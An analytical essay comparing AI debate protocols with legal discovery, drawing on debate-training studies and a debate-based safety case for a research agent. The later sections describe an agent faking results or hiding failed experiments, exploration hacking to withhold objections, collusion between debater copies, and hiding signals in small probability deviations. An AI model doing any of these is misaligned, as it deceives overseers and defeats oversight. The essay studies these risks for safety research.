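In Cooter and Rubinfeld's model, a credible threat to impose $30,000 in discovery costs moves a settlement by $15,000, even if the files contain nothing of interest. Debate has no settlement, and making an opponent do more work earns nothing by itself. In Kenton and colleagues' training, for example, the judge voted eight times on each exchange, and six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The score did not depend on how much computation each side used, so a critic that needed a long search to find the flaw earned as much as one that found it immediately.

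Exhaustion therefore matters in a debate only if it makes a debater miss a flaw. This is one of debate's clearest advantages over discovery. The evidence that legal costs push parties to settle doesn't apply to debate, and neither does much of the case for making one side pay the other's costs.

The developer still has to pay for both debaters and may try to save money. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a three-level argument with a sensitivity of 4 needs 191 debates for a 95% chance of exposing a lie. A developer that pays for only 20 can count on just a 27% chance. A lie is then more likely to survive because checking costs money, even though nobody has put pressure on an opponent.

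### Equal debaters, unequal tasks

Litigants start with different amounts of money, while a designer can give both debaters the same model and the same budget. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a judge's accuracy as how often it picks the right answer when two identical copies of a debater argue. The brake maker has a fixed set of a million documents, and $500,000 would pay for reading all of them, so equal funding would help the bus company a great deal, but it doesn't solve the corresponding problem in debate.

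An opponent that can check 10,000 of a million subclaims has a 1% chance of finding the only false one. If the designer doubles both sides' budgets, that chance rises to 2%. But the proposer can bring it back to 1% by adding one more level to its argument, splitting every subclaim in two. To add that level, the proposer has to write out only two more subclaims.

In AI debate, the inequality is between making an argument and checking it. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of questions a protocol requires depends on the argument's sensitivity and number of levels, not on either side's budget.

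Even identical debaters can have unequal chances of persuading a judge. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, yet the critic won almost every debate until they limited how many words it could use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can give one side an advantage. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides worked from the same story and could not invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first.

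Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The sample was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so a typical attempt at persuasion might have a smaller effect. They rewrote only one side at a time, while in training both debaters could learn the same techniques. The effects might then cancel out, but the experiment didn't test this.

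### A designer can refuse more than a court can

In the model in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), the true state of the world determines what each debater can say, and a designer looks for a rule for picking the winner that usually leads to the right choice. The designer assigns each debater a side, and the debater may have had no earlier connection to it. Litigants, by contrast, come to court with claims of their own, and the court owes them a decision on those claims.

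This freedom lets a designer reject every fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some true ones because it can't tell them from false ones. If a court did the same, the bus company would lose whenever its case depended on one email, and so would many others with sound claims. But a debater suffers no injustice when it loses a round it deserved to win, and training requires only that honesty earn more reward on average. The law's preference for mild first penalties and second chances is therefore a poor guide for debate.

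The person who asked the question may still suffer. Suppose a hospital asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the honest answer rests on a single good trial. A rule against fragile arguments leaves the hospital without the answer it needs. The hospital might also take the proposer's defeat as evidence that the combination is dangerous, when it shows only that the argument was fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they require stability "only for usefulness, not safety". That is fair if people treat a rejected argument as no answer and can wait for a better one.

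### What only one side knows

Discovery exists because one side holds facts that the other needs. In many debate experiments, including those in *Optimizing for Persuasion*, both debaters have the same text and only the judge lacks it, so rules about searching files and handing over documents have no purpose.

They become useful again when a debater has done work that its opponent didn't see. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research for its developer in an offline data center. It might do one to two weeks of human work in 12 hours and then send out a paper. The agent could run twenty experiments and report only the three that worked. A critic that sees only the paper is in much the same position as the bus company before discovery.

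Unlike a court, the developer owns the data center, so it can record everything the agent does and give the critic the records without relying on the agent to search its own files. But an agent could also fill those records with thousands of pointless experiments. That would be a document dump in the ordinary sense, and rules on labeling and order would again be relevant. Buhl and colleagues suggest also holding debates about the agent's actions while it works, which would let a critic object before the records accumulate.

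Even debaters that share all the evidence may leave something out. A litigant has to answer a proper request whether or not the answer helps its case, while a debater has a reason to say only what helps it win. Suppose two debaters argue about whether the brakes passed most of their 99 tests, and both know that the brakes overheat on long descents. Neither has a reason to mention the overheating if it doesn't affect the count. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found debate useful for judges who lacked the debaters' information, but cautioned that its results didn't show that debate extracts everything the debaters know. A judge can ask about overheating in a second debate, but only if the judge thinks to ask.

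### Aims other than the truth

Discovery rules also serve aims other than accuracy. Privilege and confidentiality rules protect privacy. The prospect of discovery may deter a company from hiding a defect. Courts need disputes to end, even if another year of searching might turn up more evidence. A rule that looks poor at finding the truth may therefore serve one of these other aims, so its record in court is weak evidence about how a similar rule would work in debate.

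Debate benefits from having fewer such commitments. In Kenton and colleagues' training, each player reasoned in private before speaking, but a designer who wanted the opponent to see that reasoning could show it, because there is no lawyer-client relationship to protect. A designer can also repeat a debate 191 times, more often than any court could try the same case.

But a debate that always reaches the right verdict can still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this for the version of the 2023 protocol that uses probabilities. In the most favorable case, the protocol's rules accept any error below about a sixth of a percentage point. So if the true probability is 50%, a proposer can report 50.1% to signal "yes" about some unrelated matter and 49.9% to signal "no".

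Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the proposer remains about as likely to win. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for errors that lean the same way over many rounds, which makes their particular method harder to use but doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Their result is mathematical and measures what a transcript reveals, not whether a judge would notice. A debate about a patient's treatment or a company's secrets would still need some protection for private information, which a rule that rewards only correct verdicts doesn't provide.

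### Learning from many rounds

A litigant decides whether to dump documents in one case, and its lawyers' reputations and consciences restrain it somewhat. A model in training plays thousands of debates, and the reward from each changes how it plays the next. We can therefore infer little about debate from the weakness of first-time penalties in court, because even a small average penalty can gradually make a tactic less common in training. Surveys of how many lawyers dump documents also don't show how common similar tactics would become in debate, since training tends to spread a dishonest tactic that wins on average, however rare it was at first.

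Whether training favors honesty depends on more than the rules of the debate. Buhl and colleagues set out the other conditions in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns the research agent in the data center, and the main danger is that it sabotages research, for example by faking results. They argue that the agent would be safe if four claims held:

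1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because the developer keeps training it through debates about its work.
4. The few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids trying arguments that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. A critic might never raise a good objection, in order to keep people from learning of it. Since both debaters can be copies of one model, they might hold back the same facts, a little like two litigants who settle to keep something out of court. Zero-sum scoring gives them no reason to do this, but a shared goal outside the debate could.

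Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests. In one, the developer would keep training the opponent while leaving the proposer unchanged. If the proposer's reward did not fall much, that would be some evidence that it had not been holding back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking. A commenter on the version that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) posted online objected that ruling it out might be nearly as hard as the whole problem of making an AI system trustworthy. If a model knows a secret password, for instance, people can easily check it once they have it, but the model is very unlikely to reveal it by trying arguments at random.

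The second claim needs reliable human input, because people's judgments ultimately decide who wins. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, so they worry about systematic ones, such as the biases that Liu and colleagues exploited. Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain difficult truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. A third pointed out that debates might raise kinds of questions that no person has considered. Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, broadly agreed with this last concern and said the team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty in such cases.

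Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI models deliberate, judges in the minority gave up a correct belief more often than a false one. In more varied panels, they gave up false beliefs more often.

Lechner and colleagues model debaters who never see the right answers and learn only from the judge's verdicts. They prove that for some problems, the best possible learner makes d mistakes in total when every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k when k verdicts are wrong. Leaving out constant factors, if d is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of rounds, the debaters could give wrong answers in about 10% of rounds. A learner that sees the right answers, with 1% of them corrupted, can bring its error rate down to about 1%. These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do the most harm, so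 they don't rule out that random mistakes would cancel out.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. The opposition that protects a judge from lies can therefore make it harder for the debaters to learn what is true.

The fourth claim limits where such a guarantee is useful. If 1% of the agent's 1,000 actions in a run are bad, it will take about ten bad actions. That may be tolerable if sabotage would require a hundred. Resetting the data center after each run also makes it harder to spread sabotage over several runs. The developer would also use a paper only if it passed several debates. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a false paper, five debates would all miss it about three times in 10,000. But if the judge had a blind spot, all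 five could miss the same false paper for the same reason.

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques don't support a strong argument of this kind, and they limit the sketch to settings where a few errors do little damage. A low average error rate would be much less reassuring if a single wrong answer could cause a disaster.
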